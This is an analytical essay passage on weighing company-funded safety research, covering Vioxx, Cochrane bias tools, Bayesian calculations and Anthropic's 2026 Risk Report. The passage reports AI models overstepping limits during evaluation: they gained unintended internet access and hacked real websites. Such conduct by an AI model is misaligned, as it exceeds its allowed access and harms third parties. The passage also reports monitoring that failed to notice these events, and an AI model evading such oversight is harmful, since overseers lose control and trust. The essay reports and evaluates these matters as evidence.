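Sterne's longest example was Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. A trial funded by Merck compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcer complications but five times the risk of a heart attack (1.7 to 14.5). The trial's 13 principal authors, 11 with financial ties to Merck and two employed there, wrote that the results fitted a theory that naproxen protects the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial. By then, an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Sterne concluded that the results had been "staring the scientific community in the face".

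A reader who dismissed the Vioxx trial because of its funding would also have dismissed its warning, while one who checked only the methods might have accepted the authors' explanation, which suited Merck. Sismondo, who wants reviewers to count funding as a risk of bias, also cites Vioxx. He writes that Merck improved the results of various trials through its choice of comparators, doses, patients and so on.

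Sterne thought every Cochrane review should display conflicts of interest, and that company funding could be a reason to search harder for unreported results and look closely at the comparator. In his editorial on funding disclosures, Jeffrey Drazen came closer than Sterne did to judging a trial by its methods alone.

Bero gave five reasons for scoring funding, which *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* quotes:

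- Funding fits the definition of a bias.
- Researchers have measured its effect.
- The existing checks do not capture that effect.
- A trial can have several overlapping biases.
- Funding can bias a field even when companies paid for every study in it.

She added that her opponents assumed reviewers could identify and measure every way bias arises. One objection to her proposal is that it could penalise the same fault twice. If a company influenced a study only by choosing a weak comparator, a reviewer could mark the study down for both the comparator and the funding. Roseman, who also wanted Cochrane to count conflicts of interest, replied that reviewers do not add their ratings into a single score.

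Whether Sterne or Bero is right depends on how much of the work a reviewer can see. If every protocol, result and abandoned test were available, the funder's name would add almost no information, and Sterne would be right. Bero's argument gets stronger as more of the work stays hidden.

Cochrane's revised tool for assessing risk of bias covers five sources of bias, according to *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)*, and funding is not one of them. But Cochrane considers it "highly desirable" for reviewers to address conflicts of interest, and suggests they judge whether a trial raises "notable concern". A separate Cochrane project, the *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials*, distinguishes concern about a trial from a judgement that it is biased.

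Fewer people defend a general rule of setting work aside until others have repeated it. From 2005 to 2013, the medical journal *JAMA* applied a milder version: if only a company's own statisticians had analysed its trial, the journal required an independent academic analysis before publication. In the AI debate, Yann LeCun came close to the general rule when he dismissed companies' studies, as did 1a3orn when objecting to laws based on secret evidence. The rule protects readers from false alarms but delays true ones, and outsiders may never be able to repeat a finding based on a company's private records.

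### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its source?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is an error that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A mathematical proof is equally good whether Anthropic or Moonshot publishes it. Anyone who can follow the steps doesn't need to trust the author.

A witness who says that a traffic light was red is different, because the court can't go back and look at the light. The court therefore has good reason to ask whether the witness owns one of the cars. The answer affects how likely the witness would have been to say "red" if the light had been green, but it doesn't show that the light was green.

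Outsiders can check some of the claims in most company studies but must take others on trust. They can test GLM-5.3's safeguards themselves, but they must rely on Anthropic's account of how people misuse Claude. They also have to trust a company about which tests it ran and didn't publish, because repeating the published test won't reveal the others.

A claim that outsiders could check but haven't deserves more trust than one that nobody can ever test, because the company risks being caught if it exaggerates. It deserves less trust than one that a competent outsider has tried and failed to refute.

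### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how commercial interest should change a reader's estimate. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 open-weight models are dangerous, so a reader starts with a 30% chance that any one of them is. A neutral evaluator reports danger in 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. A closed-model company looks harder and sets a lower bar for calling a model dangerous, so it reports danger in 90% of the dangerous models and 40% of the safe ones. Each reports "no danger" for the rest.

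| Who reports | True alarms | False alarms | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after "no danger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral evaluator | 240 | 140 | 63% | 10% |
| Closed-model company | 270 | 280 | 49% | 7% |

The neutral evaluator raises 380 alarms, of which 240 are true, or 63%. The company raises 550, of which 270 are true, or 49%. The same results come from a general rule:

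odds of danger after the report = odds before × (chance of this report if dangerous / chance of this report if safe)

The fraction in brackets is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, for the neutral alarm and 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25, for the company's alarm. The company's alarm is weaker evidence, but it still raises the chance of danger from 30% to 49%. It would be worthless only if the company raised alarms about safe models as often as about dangerous ones.

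The false-alarm rate matters most, and nobody has measured it for any AI company. If the company wrongly flagged 25% of safe models instead of 40%, its alarm would raise the chance of danger to 61%, almost as much as a neutral source's would. If it wrongly flagged 70%, the chance would be only 36%.

After the company's alarm, a neutral test whose errors are independent of the company's would raise the chance of danger from 49% to 79% if it also found danger, and lower it to 19% if it didn't. Another alarm from the same company, using the same method, would add much less, because whatever caused any mistake in the first result would probably cause it again.

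The same reasoning applies to parties with the opposite interest. Suppose an open-weight developer reports "no danger" for 90% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones. A "no danger" report from that developer would lower the chance of danger only to 16%, compared with 10% for the same report from a neutral source. A report of danger would raise it to 72%, more than one from a neutral source would.

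### Why a medical risk ratio cannot serve as the discount

Dividing a reader's confidence by a figure from medicine, such as the Cochrane review's risk ratio of 1.34 for favourable conclusions, can give absurd results. Suppose a reader is already 90% sure that a model is dangerous, and an alarm from a neutral source would raise that to 97%. Dividing 97% by 1.34 gives about 73%, so the same alarm from a company would leave the reader less worried than before. But an alarm that is more likely for dangerous models than for safe ones can only raise the reader's estimate, however biased its source.

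The ratio also mixes true findings with false ones. In the worked example, the company raises 550 alarms per 1,000 models and the neutral evaluator raises 380, a ratio of about 1.45. A fair company with the neutral evaluator's accuracy could produce the same ratio if it chose more suspicious models to test. If about 58% of those models were dangerous, it would also raise 550 alarms per 1,000, and about 85% of them would be true. A reader who knew only the ratio couldn't tell whether an alarm meant an 85% chance of danger or a 49% chance.

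To decide how much to discount a closed-model company's finding, a reader would need to know how often the company raises alarms about models that later prove safe. Comparisons in medicine rarely provide this figure even for companies' own drugs, let alone for the hazards of rivals' drugs.

### Why findings against interest weigh more

In the worked example, the company's report of no danger is stronger evidence than the neutral evaluator's. The company reports "no danger" for 60% of safe models but only 10% of dangerous ones, so the report is six times as likely if the model is safe. The neutral evaluator reports it for 80% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, a factor of four. The company would like to find danger in a rival's model and looks hard for it, so it probably hasn't missed much when it reports none.

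This depends on the company having tested the model carefully. If it ran a careless test that reported "no danger" for half of the dangerous models, its report would lower the chance of danger only from 30% to 26%. Silence is also much weaker evidence than a published reassurance. If the company tests only half of all models and publishes only its alarms, a model it has published nothing about would still have about a 23% chance of being dangerous.

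A company that knows readers trust findings that go against its interest might also concede something small so that they will believe something bigger. Readers should be more suspicious when the admission does the company little harm, when outsiders were about to discover the fact anyway, or when the company uses the admission to support a claim that benefits it. For example, Amodei conceded little by saying that a ban on open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, since critics had been making the same point for months. He may well have been sincere, but the admission does little to make his other claims more likely to be true.

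A company is less likely to make an admission just to look honest if doing so would lose it a lot of sales. For example, if a company reported that a competitor's model was safe enough for hospitals and banks, and they believed the report, the company would lose sales.

### Anthropic's revised estimate of its own risks

Anthropic publishes periodic assessments of the dangers of its own models. It released the second, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident in part of its assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' abilities.

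The revision looks like a finding against interest, though a weaker one than the headline suggests. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a warning about its own products could worry investors and customers. But the new rating was still "low", and the company was not slowing development broadly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its own arguments "likely still support" the older rating and attributed the change to uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

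Warnings about powerful AI can also be part of Anthropic's sales pitch. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic presented its share offering as a step towards reducing the dangers it described. Companies that sell shares also have a legal reason to list dangers, since investors may sue if a company leaves out a serious risk it knew about.

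A less publicised disclosure was much more clearly against Anthropic's interest. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talked to its models and rated them. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the records of flagged conversations, so the only way to find those conversations was to search the original transcripts.

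Anthropic later searched the transcripts with one of its own models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models' safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company then raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's admission that a Claude filter was broken weakens the main safety argument for closed models, that the developer can see and stop misuse. It also doesn't make Claude look more capable. The admission is therefore strong evidence that closed-model safeguards can fail unnoticed. The claim that nobody misused the gap deserves less weight, because it suits Anthropic and only Anthropic could check it.

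Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited Anthropic with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". He was less impressed by the company's argument that its monitoring would catch a badly misaligned model. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests.

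Other changes were more convenient for Anthropic. Its earlier threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The new threshold requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic wrote that its models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but a company that reports bad news about one risk can still make a choice that favours itself on another.

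Outsiders checked some of the ratings. METR reviewed Anthropic's February and August estimates for automated research, a separate risk that comes from AI speeding up scientific and technical work. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of "very low". METR drew on extensive private data to review the August estimate in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

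The August misalignment rating received a lighter check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, so they had little chance of finding anything Anthropic had left out of it. The company could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they did not change their conclusions before publication.

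Anthropic also had one of its Claude models review the misalignment section, with access to internal messages and code. The review described the section as largely faithful but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for fully redacting an informative incident. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but publishing these criticisms was somewhat against Anthropic's interest.

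All this gives readers some reason to trust Anthropic more when it describes its own failures, but less reason to trust its warnings about GLM-5.3. A company can be honest about its own mistakes and still judge a rival by a harsher standard, or leave a reassuring test of the rival's model unpublished.

### Questions for a reader

Readers who don't have time to repeat a study can ask these questions, roughly in order of importance:

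1. Has anyone without a stake tested the same claim?
2. What result would the company have preferred, and did it get that result?
3. What did the company compare the model with, and did it put equal effort into both?
4. Did it say in advance what would count as dangerous?
5. What else did it test?
6. Does the conclusion go further than the results?

The table applies them to OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, one of the best-documented company studies in this field, and to Amodei's remark in an interview that DeepSeek's model had done the worst on a bioweapons test.

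| Question | OpenAI's gpt-oss study | Amodei's DeepSeek remark |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test? | Partial: SecureBio helped with some tests, but the retrained model is private | CAISI later found a similar pattern, with newer models and different questions |
| Preferred result? | Little danger, which OpenAI found | Weak safeguards in a rival's model, which Anthropic found |
| Fair comparison? | Named models and published scores; the unequal effort counted against OpenAI | No named models or scores |
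| Threshold in advance? | OpenAI said yes but kept it private | None given |
| Other tests? | Not fully known | Unknown |
| Conclusion too strong? | Mostly careful about marginal risk, less secure on absolute risk | He said the model was not yet literally dangerous |

A reader can give OpenAI's finding on marginal risk considerable weight, even though it suited the company, but should discount its finding on absolute risk more heavily.

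Amodei's remark should have made readers think it more likely that DeepSeek's model refused less often than others, and the later tests made it more likely still. The remark gave almost no evidence about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. His comment that the model was not yet dangerous deserves slightly more trust than his warning, because it weakened that warning.

### What it costs to dismiss a true warning

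Readers who ignore whatever a closed-model company writes about open-weight models would, in the worked example, ignore 550 alarms, 270 of them true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ignoring a true alarm does 30 units of harm, acting on a false one does 20, and running a neutral test does 1.

| Response to the 550 alarms | Harm from dangers missed | Harm from false alarms | Cost of tests | Total |
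|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them all | 8,100 | 0 | 0 | 8,100 |
| Act on them all | 0 | 5,600 | 0 | 5,600 |
| Order a neutral test and act only if it agrees | 1,620 | 1,120 | 550 | 3,290 |

Testing works best here, even though the neutral evaluator misses 54 of the 270 dangerous models. Acting on every alarm becomes the better policy when the stakes are much higher. If each missed danger did 300 units of harm, the total loss from acting on every alarm would still be 5,600 units, compared with 17,870 from waiting for tests. But a government that believed the stakes were that high would have reason to test every capable model before release, and should not rely on warnings from competitors at all.

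False alarms also hurt people, though those people may be harder to identify. A needless restriction could deprive a startup of an affordable model or a hospital of software it can run without sending patients' records to another company. Security teams might lose tools like the ones Hugging Face used to investigate the attack on its systems.

If readers discount every company study equally, as the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment roughly did, they also weaken companies' incentive to do careful work. A company would gain little by publishing its scores, putting equal effort into both models or paying for an outside review.

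Some evidence also exists only inside the companies. No outsider could have discovered from public information that Anthropic's biological filters had been off for eleven months, or seen the spies using Claude Code. Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web pointed out that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If readers dismiss such disclosures as marketing, other companies will have even less reason to publish theirs.
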